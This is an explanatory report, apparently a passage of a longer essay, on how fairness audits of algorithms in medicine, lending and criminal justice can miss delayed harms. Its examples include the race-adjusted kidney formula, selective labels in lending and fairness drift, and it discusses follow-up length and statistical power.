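A single comparison of patients' health exposed the problem, but longer follow-up of costs might never have done so. Suppose treating a given level of illness costs $10,000 a year for white patients and $8,000 for Black patients, who get less care for it. If the score predicts costs perfectly, Black and white patients with a predicted cost of $10,000 will both cost that much, but the Black patients will be about 25% sicker. An auditor could track their spending for five years without finding a gap. Costs would diverge only if undertreated illness later led to expensive emergencies.

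### A formula that delayed transplant eligibility

In other cases the harm is itself a delay. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to calculate the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), a measure of how well the kidneys filter blood. A lower value means worse kidney function. For years the standard equations also raised the result for patients identified as Black. This adjustment dates from 1999 and rested partly on studies with few Black participants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test helps Black patients* (2026).

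The equation is a simple formula, not machine learning, but like COMPAS, it gives each person a score that officials compare with a cut-off. US patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR falls to 20, and priority for a kidney from a deceased donor depends largely on that waiting time.

The race coefficient raised a Black patient's eGFR by about 16%. When the official figure reached 20, the same patient's eGFR without the coefficient was about 17.3. The resulting delay in reaching 20 depends on how fast the disease progresses. A patient whose race-free eGFR falls by 1.5 points a year takes about 1.8 years to go from 20 to 17.3, while a patient who loses five points a year takes between six and seven months.

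Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race*, measured the delay in 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. The participants enrolled at seven US centres between 2003 and 2008 and had creatinine tests every year. For each person, the researchers calculated when the eGFR would first drop below 20 with and without the coefficient.

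Of the 1,616 people who started at 20 or above, 462 crossed the threshold with the coefficient and 589 without it. The median time to crossing was 13.9 years with the coefficient and 12.0 years without it, a delay of 1.9 years. These medians are somewhat uncertain because fewer than half of participants had 12 years of follow-up. The hazard ratio is more certain. Without the coefficient, people reached the threshold at 1.35 times the rate (confidence interval 1.29 to 1.41).

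This comparison avoids most of the objections to the Broward test because it applies both formulas to the same person's blood test. Differences in housing, income or medical care therefore can't explain the gap between the results. However, the comparison doesn't show when doctors referred patients, and some may have done so before or after patients reached the threshold.

How long it takes to see the delay depends on how close patients are to the threshold. The table gives the number of people who cross it per 100 person-years of follow-up. The last column uses these rates to estimate how many more people would qualify within a year without the coefficient, assuming each rate is constant.

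| eGFR at the start | Rate with the coefficient | Rate without it | Hazard ratio | Extra people qualifying in one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 22.2 | 41.2 | 1.81 | 14 per 100 |
| 30 to 44 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 1.38 | 2.2 per 100 |
| 45 to 59 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 1.32 | 0.7 per 100 |
| 60 or above | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.26 | 0.3 per 100 |

A one-year audit would have found a large effect in patients with advanced disease but almost none in patients with milder disease. Discovering the bias didn't require follow-up, though, because the coefficient was written into the formula. Long follow-up was useful for measuring how much time patients lost to the bias.

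The formula could still have been fair in one sense if its higher results had been accurate. Zelnick and colleagues checked this in 311 participants by injecting a tracer and measuring how fast the kidneys cleared it. On average, the equation overestimated kidney function by 3.1 points with the coefficient and underestimated it by 1.7 points without the coefficient. Among people whose measured function was between 20 and 25, where an error matters most for eligibility, the equation overestimated function by 5.1 points with the coefficient and 1.3 points without it, though the 1.3-point error could be due to chance.

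Removing race from a formula doesn't guarantee a better result. Zelnick and colleagues also tested an equation with no race coefficient, based on the blood protein cystatin C. It overestimated kidney function by 5.6 points, and people reached the threshold no sooner than with the race-based equation. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* describes a disease-risk score for which dropping race would have hurt Black patients, because their family history was less completely recorded and the race-blind version underpredicted their risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the higher-risk half under the race-blind version and 74.4% under the race-adjusted version.

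### Giving patients their waiting time back

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the US transplant system, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function (eGFR) in July 2022. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* notes, the ban did not help Black patients who were already waiting. From January 2023, OPTN therefore required hospitals to search old records for the date when each of these patients would have qualified under a race-neutral formula, and to backdate the patient's waiting time to that date.

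HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants in Black individuals* (2026) summarises a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues of 181,314 transplant candidates. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received a waiting-time correction, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The corrections totalled 51,061 years, or about 2.4 years per person, so some patients must have lost far more time than the median.

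Khazanchi and colleagues compared the level and trend of transplant rates before and after the policy began. The rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings when the policy took effect, then fell by 0.10 per 1,000 each month. The rate among other candidates did not change significantly at the start, but it then fell at the same pace. The decline therefore probably had a cause that affected everyone, rather than being a sign that the benefit had faded.

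The US transplant registry monitored the same policy with a time-to-event design. In *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024) analysed 166,099 adults who were on the waiting list at some point in the 14 months before or after the policy began. They modelled the rate of deceased-donor transplants and, separately, the rate of death or removal from the list because of worsening health. Both models adjusted for characteristics such as age, diagnosis and time on dialysis, and let the rates change from month to month separately for Black and other candidates.

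The transplant rate rose significantly for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list declined over time, with no apparent racial difference after the policy began. Lyden and colleagues caution that most people who had received extra time were still waiting for a transplant. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that only 7,484 of the candidates given extra time had received a transplant by June 2025.

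An auditor who looked only at transplant rates could miss other effects of the delay. OPTN (2024) also planned to track how many Black candidates join the list before starting dialysis, how long they wait, and how many die while waiting. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing 'race adjustment' may improve kidney transplant odds* explains that patients who avoid dialysis, or need it only briefly, generally do better. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* says that researchers still need to study the longer-term outcomes of the corrections.

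The correction also depended on old records, and many were missing. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports what happened to 274 Black patients at one hospital who were eligible for extra time.

| Outcome | Patients | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 | 39.8% |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 | 38.1% |
| Had already left the waiting list | 26 | 9.5% |
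| Had already received a transplant | 26 | 9.5% |
| Had died | 9 | 3.3% |

Nationally, about a third of Black candidates' listings received a correction in the first year, according to research by Jesse Schold that Glasgow (2026) describes in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List*. The share varied between transplant centres, possibly because some had more eligible patients and others were better at finding old test results. Schold also points out that people with better access to care have more tests on file, which makes it easier to prove they qualified earlier.

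The same problem can distort any audit that dates an event by a medical test. On average, a patient tested every year will learn of a change about six months after it happens, while one tested every three months will learn of it after about six weeks. A group tested less often will seem to fall ill later even if its disease progresses at the same speed. Patients who never see a doctor before their kidneys fail have no earlier test results that an audit could use to date their disease.

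### A survival gap that closes while its causes persist

Longer follow-up can also hide a disparity. Plečko studied deaths after admission to intensive care, using records of 249,958 patients, 10,436 of them Indigenous, from 181 Australian hospitals between January 2023 and July 2024. For about three weeks after admission, the survival of Indigenous patients fell further behind that of other patients. The gap then narrowed, and after 80 days it was no longer distinguishable from zero. At 180 days, the estimate slightly favoured Indigenous patients.

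These are outcomes of hospital care, not of an AI system's decisions. They are still a warning for auditors of medical AI, because an audit at six months would miss a disparity that was detectable at three weeks.

Plečko divided the gap at each date into three parts:

- The direct part is the difference between Indigenous and other patients who have the same background and the same clinical condition.
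- The indirect part comes from differences in clinical condition, such as the diagnosis, the severity of the illness and whether the admission was planned.
- The spurious part comes from differences in age, sex and the wealth of the patient's neighbourhood. Plečko assumes that these are associated with Indigenous status but not caused by it.

The calculation rests on a survival probability that mixes features of the two groups. Let z stand for a patient's background and w for their clinical condition. The probability of surviving beyond time t is then

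S(a, b, c) = sum over all z and w of P(T > t | a, z, w) × P(w | b, z) × P(z | c)

Here a is the group that supplies the survival rates for patients with a given background and condition, b is the group that supplies the clinical conditions, and c is the group that supplies the backgrounds. If all three are "Indigenous", the formula gives the actual survival of Indigenous patients. The change in survival when a becomes "other" is the direct part of the gap. Then changing b adds the indirect part, and changing c adds the spurious part. With all three changed, the formula gives the actual survival of other patients, so the three parts add up to the whole gap.

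The numbers below are invented but follow the pattern Plečko found. A positive number means that other patients survive more often than Indigenous patients.

| Days since admission | Direct part | Indirect part | Spurious part | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.6 points | +2.0 points | −0.6 points | +0.8 points |
| 180 | −1.0 points | +3.5 points | −2.5 points | 0.0 points |

The total gap disappears by day 180 even though every part of it has grown. In the real data, the indirect part reached almost three percentage points by day 50, a large difference given that fewer than one in ten patients died, and it kept growing until day 180. Indigenous patients arrived with more chronic and acute illness, which lowered their survival, but they were also younger on average, which raised it. The direct part also favoured Indigenous patients and levelled off after about 50 days.

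With about 10,000 Indigenous patients and a death rate of 10%, a simple comparison of survival has a margin of error of about ±0.6 percentage points. The study could therefore have detected a late gap much smaller than the indirect part, so too little data alone does not explain the zero total.

The meaning of the three parts is more debatable. If Indigenous people become critically ill at younger ages because of poorer health, their lower average age in intensive care is a sign of disadvantage, and "spurious" is a misleading name for its effect. The same applies to neighbourhood wealth if discrimination helped determine where people live. Plečko also acknowledges that genetic differences and living in remote areas could distort the estimates. Longer follow-up can't check these assumptions about causes.

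A test that compares people with the same risk score would miss much of this pattern. If the score fully captured patients' ages, backgrounds and illnesses, the comparison would remove the indirect and spurious parts and leave only the direct part. In these data, Indigenous patients would then appear to do better than expected. That might be a correct finding about the score, but it would not explain why Indigenous patients arrive sicker.

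The choice of outcome also affects whether the gap seems to close. When Plečko analysed readmission to intensive care in the same patients, the estimated gap grew over time, with Indigenous patients returning sooner. The estimates were too uncertain for firm conclusions about the size of each part of the gap.

Readmission is harder to study because a patient who dies can't be readmitted. Plečko estimated what would happen if death did not prevent readmission. Patients who die early might also have been those most likely to return, but the strength of this link can't be measured from the records and has to be assumed. Plečko therefore repeated the analysis assuming a weak, a moderate and a strong link.

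### Deaths from other causes

Many medical studies treat death from another cause as ordinary censoring. *Competing Risks* (Jeanselme, Tom and Barrett, 2025) cites a review of 50 medical papers, 70% of which involved competing events. More than half of those papers did not deal with the events properly.

People who die of cancer can't later have a heart attack, so censoring them overstates how many people will have one, just as censoring refinanced loans overstates defaults.

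Jeanselme and colleagues prove how large the error is:

(estimated risk − actual risk) / estimated risk = the chance that a competing event comes first, among people who would otherwise have had the event by that date

The error is therefore larger in a group whose members die of other causes more often. The next example uses invented, constant yearly rates and ten years of follow-up.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
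|---|---|---|---|
| New heart disease per 100 people at risk per year | 2 | 3 | |
| Deaths from other causes per 100 people at risk per year | 1 | 5 | |
| Actual share developing heart disease | 17.3% | 20.7% | 3.4 points |
| Estimate with deaths treated as censored | 18.1% | 25.9% | 7.8 points |

Censoring the deaths more than doubles the measured gap. In relative terms, the estimate is about 5% too high in group A and about 20% too high in group B. Longer follow-up increases the overestimation because more people have time to die of other causes.

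The mistake can also hide a difference, as in the loan repayment example. If group B developed heart disease at the same yearly rate as group A, the estimate would be 18.1% for both, but only 14.4% of group B would develop it.

Jeanselme and colleagues tested the effect on 4,434 participants in the Framingham Heart Study, a US heart disease study that followed people for over 20 years. They compared groups by age and sex, not by race. About 26% of participants aged 50 or over died of other causes during the study, compared with 11% of younger participants. A model that accounted for these deaths made better-calibrated predictions, especially for older people, and narrowed the accuracy gap between the age groups.

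The improvement was clearest for predictions one year ahead. At ten years, it was close to zero and smaller than the variation between repeated tests, even though correct handling of deaths should in theory matter more over longer periods. The Framingham results are therefore weaker evidence than the proof.

Even a small error in estimated risk can affect treatment. US guidelines recommend considering cholesterol-lowering drugs for many people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease is at least 10%. In the Framingham data, accounting for deaths from other causes would have spared 1.8% of people over 40 unnecessary treatment, but left another 0.2% without treatment they needed. Ignoring those deaths added 3.5 times as much overtreatment for men as for women.

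Results can also depend on the length of the prediction window. *Towards Fair Predictions* proposes a measure based on the order of events instead. For pairs of patients from different groups, it measures how often the score gives the higher risk to the one who falls ill first. Suppose a score is right in 80% of pairs where the patient from group A falls ill first, but in only 60% of pairs where the patient from group B does. If a clinic used the score to decide whom to see first, patients from group B would more often wait behind people with less urgent needs. An auditor could find this disparity even if the score worked equally well within each group.

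### Cancers found between screenings

Some evaluations of deployed medical AI already depend on later outcomes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, January 2026) reports results from a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists read some women's breast scans with help from AI, while two radiologists read each of the other women's scans without it.

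On the day of a scan, researchers can count the cancers that radiologists find but not the ones they miss. Doctors may discover a missed cancer only when a woman develops symptoms before her next screening. They call this an interval cancer. Some interval cancers were visible on the earlier scan, and others grew quickly afterwards.

The trial needed these later diagnoses to calculate sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening detected. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Interval cancers also help show whether the additional detections are useful. If AI mainly found slow-growing tumours that would never have caused symptoms, detections would rise but interval cancers would not fall.

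Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. By Schoenfeld's formula, a trial with two equal arms would need about 1,900 interval cancers for an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of that size. A trial of 106,000 women would reach that number only if about 18 in every 1,000 had an interval cancer, which is many times the usual rate.

The main results compare women screened with and without AI, not racial or income groups, so they can't show whether some groups benefited less than others. Finding that out would take even more data. If AI reduced interval cancers by 12% in one social group and had no effect in another of the same size, researchers would need about 7,700 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Pooling data from several national screening programmes could provide that many cases, but only if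 the programmes recorded which women's scans had been read with AI and could link those records to later diagnoses and to each woman's ethnicity or income.

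## Which delayed harms would such a test miss?

The recidivism test follows people from one decision to one event. In lending or hiring, such a test would have three problems that longer follow-up doesn't solve. It would leave out everyone the lender or employer refused. It would end before the next decision, so it could not detect how a loan or a default changes a borrower's later scores. And because it groups people by time since the decision, it could fail to distinguish a system that becomes less fair over the years from one that was unfair all along.

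### Refused applicants

A lender must approve a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it, and an employer must hire someone to learn how well they work. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because the data include them only for people who received a certain decision.

In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
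| Approved | 60 | 30 |
| Approved and repaid | 54 | 27 |
| Refused | 40 | 70 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 8 | 35 |

In both groups, 90% of borrowers repay. If defaults also happen at the same pace, the survival curves coincide and a log-rank test will find no disparity, however long the follow-up. But 62 people in each group would have repaid a loan, and the lender approved 87% of them in group A and only 44% in group B.

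An auditor would notice on the first day that the lender approved twice as many people from group A. The lender could reply that group B's applicants were riskier. That is false in this example, but the auditor couldn't disprove it from the borrowers' records.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) proved in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this is a general problem. They considered three measures of fairness: the share of each group that would repay, the share of decisions that are correct, and the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender approves. On any of these measures, two groups can have no gap among accepted people but still have one among all applicants. The third measure can never show a gap among accepted people, however unfair the refusals were, because the lender approved all of them and the share is therefore 100% in every group.

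Their solution is to predict the missing outcomes. A model estimates whether each refused applicant would have repaid, and the auditor combines these predictions with the real outcomes of borrowers. Errors in the predictions then distort the result. For the share of each group that would repay,

measured gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

Here the gap is group B's rate minus group A's, r is the share of a group that the lender refused, and e is the average error (predicted repayment rate minus true rate) among those refused.

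Suppose the model predicts that 20% of refused applicants in each group would have repaid. This is right for group A, but the true figure for group B is 50%. Since the lender refused 70% of group B, the auditor would estimate the group's overall repayment rate at 41% instead of 62%, an error of 21 percentage points, and wrongly conclude that group B was less creditworthy. The auditor would also estimate that the lender approved 66% of group B's creditworthy applicants instead of 44%, and so would miss about half of the real disparity.

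Valdrighi and colleagues estimate the prediction error among refused applicants by giving extra weight to accepted applicants who resemble them. This works only if every type of applicant who might be refused also had some chance of acceptance. A lender that never approves anyone with a score below 600 has no borrowers who resemble an applicant with a score of 550. The researchers' algorithm therefore accepts some applicants whose predicted outcomes are uncertain, and avoids policies that would make accepted and refused people too different to compare.

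They tested it in a simulation where the lender starts with 1,000 units of money and a borrower's score, from 1 to 10, rises by one after a repayment and falls by one after a default. The table gives the average gap between groups in the share of creditworthy applicants approved.

| Lending algorithm | Gap in percentage points | Lender's final money |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard algorithms | 30 to 41 | 1,625 to 1,630 |
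| Algorithm that knows every applicant's true outcome | 5 | 1,157 |
| New algorithm | 3 | 1,246 |

Three of the four standard algorithms tried to limit unfairness, but they could measure it only among accepted people. The new algorithm nearly removed the gap, though the lender's profit was about 60% lower. It did less well in a simulation of school admissions, where the gap in the share of students able to pass an exam stayed at 12 percentage points and no algorithm reached the target of five.

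A real lender could use the same idea by approving a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and following them along with everyone else. It might not need to approve the riskiest applicants. One version of the algorithm refused anyone whose chance of approval it set below 25%, and the gap in the lending simulation was still only five points. Deciding bail at random would be harder to justify.

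An auditor can sometimes learn about refused applicants without an experiment. If two loan officers receive similar applicants, and one approves 80% while the other approves 50%, the more lenient officer's records include people the stricter one would have refused. Credit bureaus may also have records of refused applicants' other debts, which Blattner and Nelson used in their mortgage study.

### Loans that change a group's scores

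A borrower's credit score changes after each loan, and the new score affects the next application. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled how lending rules affect a group's average score through this process. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the borrower's chance of repaying, the expected change is

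75 × p − 150 × (1 − p) = 225 × p − 150

The expected change in score is zero when p is 150/225, or two-thirds. A loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying therefore lowers that person's expected score, even though they will probably repay.

If a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. On average, loans to people with a chance between 67% and 80% lose money for the lender but raise the borrowers' scores. Below 67%, loans on average lose money for the lender and lower the borrowers' scores.

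The next table applies these numbers to an invented group with five bands of equal size. The lender starts with the safest band and adds the others one at a time.

| Share of the group with a loan | Repayment chance in the newest band | Expected score change in that band | Change in the whole group's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +53 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 75% | +19 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 55% | −26 | +9.0 |
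| 80% | 35% | −71 | −5.3 |
| 100% | 15% | −116 | −28.5 |

A lender interested only in profit would approve 20% of the group. Approving 40% would raise the group's average score more. Approving 60% would raise it less than approving 20%, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Approving 80% would lower the average, which they call active harm. A rule requiring equal approval rates could cause active harm if the lender approved 80% of a better-off group and had to match that rate in this one.

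Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-seeking lender never causes active harm as long as its break-even point is stricter than the borrowers'. This guarantee doesn't extend to fairness rules that require equal approval rates, either across whole groups or among the people in each group who would repay. Those rules can raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it.

They then ran the model on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, taken from the Federal Reserve's study of credit scoring. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered Black applicants' average score. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates did not lower the average, because the lender was more cautious and approved fewer people overall. Equalizing approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average in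 either case.

A within-score comparison would miss this harm. In the theoretical version of the model, the chance of repayment depends only on the score, so people with the same score default at the same rate regardless of group. An auditor could repeat the log-rank test after every round of loans and find no disparity, even as one group's average score fell and its members found it harder to borrow. The data would include each default but not its effect on the borrower's next application.

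The model covers only one round of loans, assumes that a refusal doesn't affect a person's score, and takes the gains and losses of 75 and 150 points as given. Liu and colleagues also found that fairness rules are less likely to backfire if the lender underestimates a group's ability to repay. That finding offers little reassurance about US credit scores, which the lending studies found to overestimate Black borrowers' ability to repay.

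To detect the effect, an auditor would need to recheck all applicants' scores later, including those of people the lender refused. A recession could also lower one group's average, so the lender would ideally apply a lower cut-off to a random half of applicants. If individual score changes had a standard deviation of 100 points, detecting a five-point difference between the two halves' average changes with 80% power would take about 6,300 people in each half.

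Some researchers train models using these later outcomes. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that keeps the chance of producing a model with unfair long-term effects below a limit the user chooses. Gohar and colleagues explain that such methods first learn from past records, then estimate the delayed impact by reweighting data on later outcomes. These methods therefore work only if someone has recorded those outcomes.

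### When fairer lending costs less later

Feedback can also favour fairer policies. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, also by Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, gives conditions under which a fairer policy costs the lender less after deployment.

The lender in their model chooses a cut-off for each group by minimising

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

The fairness weight λ runs from 0, where only the lender's loss counts, to 1, where only unfairness counts. On past data, a higher weight can never reduce the lender's loss. The researchers ask whether this is still true when the lender applies the same cut-offs to applicants whose scores have changed because of its earlier decisions.

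Suppose a lender earns 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default. It then breaks even on average when the borrower's chance of repaying is 5/6, or 83%. If a borrower at that point repays, their score rises, and their chance of repaying the next loan might be 90%. That loan would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the borrower defaults, their score falls and the lender refuses them next time, so it loses nothing more. Approving the first loan is therefore worth 0.83 × 0.4, or about 0.33, in the second round, while refusing it is worth nothing. So a slightly lower cut-off for the first loan would increase the lender's second-round earnings.

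This argument leads to a theorem about Rawlsian fairness, which tries to improve the position of the worse-off group. Suppose applicants from that group at the break-even point end up, on average, less costly to the lender if approved than if refused. Then every fairness weight below a certain positive level is a poor choice, because a higher weight would make the lender or the worse-off group better off after deployment without hurting the other.

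The result is weaker if fairness means closing the gap between groups, since a lender can also do that by refusing more people from the better-off group. In one simulation, the lender raised the cut-off for white applicants from about 600 to 700 and lost good customers. Its second-round loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

The main simulations used Rawlsian fairness and 500,000 applicants drawn from the same Federal Reserve data. A default always lowered a borrower's score by 150 points, but the reward for repayment varied. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

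| Points gained by repaying | Repayment chance at which a loan leaves the expected score unchanged | Lowest fairness weight that no fairer policy beats | Cut-off for Black applicants at that weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 80% | 0.09 | About 620 |
| 75 | 67% | 0.19 | About 580 |
| 150 | 50% | 0.27 | About 550 |

The more a borrower gains by repaying, the stronger the case for lending to more people. The cut-off for white applicants did not change at these weights.

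The comparison covers only the second round of loans, so it leaves out the money the lender loses on the extra first-round approvals. A lender that cares about both rounds would have less reason to lower its cut-off. The policies also use a different cut-off for each racial group, which may be illegal in lending.

An auditor who finds that a system has become more accurate can't assume that the people it scores are better off. In one of the paper's simulations, repayment never raised scores, but default still lowered them. The lender judged its decisions by their accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. Approving more Black applicants made the lender's decisions more accurate in the second round, but only because many of the new borrowers defaulted, their scores fell, and the lender could then correctly refuse them. Black applicants' average chance of repaying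 fell at the same time.

Both this paper and the one by Liu and colleagues rely on models and simulations that use credit-score data from 2003. Neither followed real borrowers from one loan to the next. They are good evidence that a lending rule can have these effects, but they don't measure how often lenders' actual systems do.

### Models that become less fair over time

Following people for longer also can't reveal fairness drift, the change over calendar time that Davis and colleagues examined in veterans' surgery records.

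Davis and colleagues' data cover 1.74 million operations, including about 172,000 from 2013 that they used to develop and test three models. The models predict death, readmission and pneumonia, and don't use race as an input. Davis and colleagues left one version of each model unchanged and updated the other whenever monitoring showed that its predicted risks had become less accurate for patients as a whole. Over ten years, they updated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

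The gaps between groups changed in several ways. Calibration here means how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates of complications.

| Model and measure | Groups | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, accuracy | Black and white patients | Gap widened | Accuracy improved for both groups, but the gap remained |
| Readmission, accuracy | Black and white patients | Gap stable | Little change |
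| Readmission, accuracy | Women and men | Gap widened | Gap returned to near its original size |
| Mortality, accuracy | Women and men | Gap widened | Gap widened less |
| Pneumonia, calibration | Women and men | Gap narrowed | Gap stayed wider than without updates |

The last row shows why an auditor should look at each group's results as well as the gap between them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration got worse for men and stayed about the same for women, so the gap narrowed without anyone benefiting. The updates improved calibration more for men, which restored the gap. Men had about 90% of the operations, so an update designed to work well for patients overall mostly reflects what works for men.

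The measures can also move in opposite directions. In the unchanged pneumonia model, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed while the accuracy gap widened. An auditor who tracked only calibration would have reported a shrinking disparity and missed the growing gap in accuracy.

Davis and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. They tested many trends without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter significance threshold of 1%. They built the models themselves, so no hospital used the predictions to treat patients, and the widening gaps could not have harmed anyone. But they cite a model that hospitals did rely on, a system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, it produced 43% more alerts, and staff temporarily turned it off.

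Each outcome took only 30 days to observe, so Davis and colleagues could detect the drift with short quarterly audits. Yearly audits would similarly have shown the narrowing gap in Barcelona's shortlists.

Drift is harder to recognise when the outcome takes years to appear, because it can look like a delayed harm. In this invented example, a lender scores one large group of borrowers at the start of 2020 and another of the same size at the start of 2022. Between those dates it fixes part of a racial disparity. The data run through the end of 2023, and the table gives the hazard ratio for default.

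| Time since the score | Scored in 2020 | Scored in 2022 | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | About 1.3 |
| Years 3 and 4 | 1.5 | No data yet | 1.5 |

For each group of borrowers, the disparity stays constant with time since the decision, and the system has become fairer. But in the combined data, the disparity seems to grow with that time. If the lender had made the system less fair instead, the disparity would seem to fade.

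A change in the mix of people scored earlier and later can't explain the result in Broward County. Nearly everyone in those records could have been followed for at least 15 months, so the mix hardly changes before month nine. In studies where it might matter, an auditor can compare people scored in different years after the same length of follow-up. The federal PATTERN reviews allow this comparison for the 2018 and 2019 releases.

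### Judges who return to old habits

The effects of a risk score can also change because officials start using it differently. A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk assessment when they set bail. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the law professor Megan Stevenson, examined the results in more than one million criminal cases.

In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). The increase was larger for people the tool rated as low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the overall increase had disappeared. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

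The 13-point figure describes the conditions that judges set, not how many more people were released. Stevenson found only a small increase in pretrial release overall. One likely reason is that some people who no longer had to post bail could have paid it. Missed court dates and crime before trial also increased.

An evaluation in the first year would have overestimated the law's lasting effect on judges. Following that year's defendants for longer would not have corrected the mistake, because their bail hearings happened while judges were still paying attention to the tool. An auditor would need to check new bail decisions every month or quarter and record how often judges depart from the tool's recommendations. Judges set bail within days of an arrest, so these checks would need almost no follow-up.

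Stevenson found, after accounting for different trends across Kentucky's regions, that the assessments had no effect on racial disparities in pretrial detention, so Kentucky is not an example of a racial disparity that appeared late. Differing regional trends are a problem for any audit that compares outcomes before and after a system is introduced. If detention was already falling faster in mostly white counties, for example, the racial gap would have widened even without the new law, and an auditor who looked only at statewide totals might have blamed the risk assessment.

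## When should an audit follow outcomes over time, and how?

Frequent checks of new decisions would have caught the change among Kentucky's judges, but they can't show whether people with the same score later fare equally well. To find that out, an auditor has to observe outcomes. The auditor must decide whether to record the date of each event or only whether it happened by a cut-off and, separately, how long to wait before analysing the records. Dates are usually easy to record and improve even a short audit. Waiting has serious drawbacks, and most objections to time-to-event audits are about the wait.

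### What event dates add

Suppose a lender issues 10,000 loans evenly over three years, 20% of them to members of a minority group, and an auditor examines the loans at the end of the third year. Among borrowers with the same score, 2% of the majority's open loans default each year, and the minority's rate is 1.25 times as high.

An auditor who counts defaults within two years can use only the first year's loans, because later loans are too recent. Those loans produce about 137 defaults in their first two years. A time-to-event analysis includes every loan for as long as the auditor has observed it, so it uses all of the roughly 308 defaults so far.

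With event dates, the auditor can also see when the groups' curves separate. Han and colleagues argue for this kind of analysis in recidivism research, and *Towards Fair Predictions* makes a related argument in medicine.

### The costs of waiting

A faulty system stays in use while an audit waits for outcomes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome a "blind period". It lasts days or weeks for card fraud and can last years for medical predictions. Banks also need time to validate a replacement model, so it can take six months or more to confirm a suspected problem.

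Some researchers therefore favour monitoring systems as they run. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) present a tool that tracks fairness measures during operation and warns when a gap exceeds a chosen limit. They want regulators to be able to act early as well as investigate afterwards. In one example, they monitored content moderation in the Google Play Store during December 2025. Automated systems handled more than 90% of the moderation decisions on Italian and English content throughout the month, but the share for German often fell below 80%. Detecting this disparity didn't require following outcomes over time because it was in the decisions themselves.

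Their other example uses COMPAS and defines recidivism as a new offence within two years. A live version of that monitor could not count anyone as not having reoffended until two years had passed. In the early months, its true positive rates would cover only people who reoffended quickly.

The system may also have changed by the time the audit is finished. A finding about the old version comes too late to prevent the original decisions, but it can still guide the next version or justify compensation, as when US hospitals restored waiting time to Black kidney patients.

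Longer follow-up also leaves more time for recessions, new policing practices and other outside events to affect the groups differently, and for records to disappear.

Longer follow-up is worth these drawbacks only if the extra months provide information that the auditor could not get sooner. That depends mainly on how many events occur and on whether the gap is there from the start.

### How long one lender would have to wait

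Now suppose that the lender issues all 10,000 loans at once. Schoenfeld's formula gives the number of defaults the auditor needs for an 80% chance of detecting a hazard ratio of 1.25 in a single test at the 5% level:

d = (1.96 + 0.84)² / [0.2 × 0.8 × (ln 1.25)²] ≈ 985

The figure would be about 630 if the groups were the same size. It is higher because the minority group is small, so most defaults come from the majority and add little information about the difference between the groups.

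The 10,000 loans produce about 210 defaults in the first year, so reaching 985 defaults takes about five years. The table compares this lender with one that issues ten times as many loans.

| Time since the loans began | Defaults, 10,000 loans | Power | Defaults, 100,000 loans | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 104 | 15% | 1,044 | 82% |
| 1 year | 208 | 25% | 2,078 | 98% |
| 2 years | 411 | 44% | 4,112 | Over 99% |
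| 5 years | 996 | 80% | 9,963 | Over 99% |

A one-year audit of the smaller lender would miss the disparity three times out of four, while the larger lender would have enough defaults to test for it after about six months.

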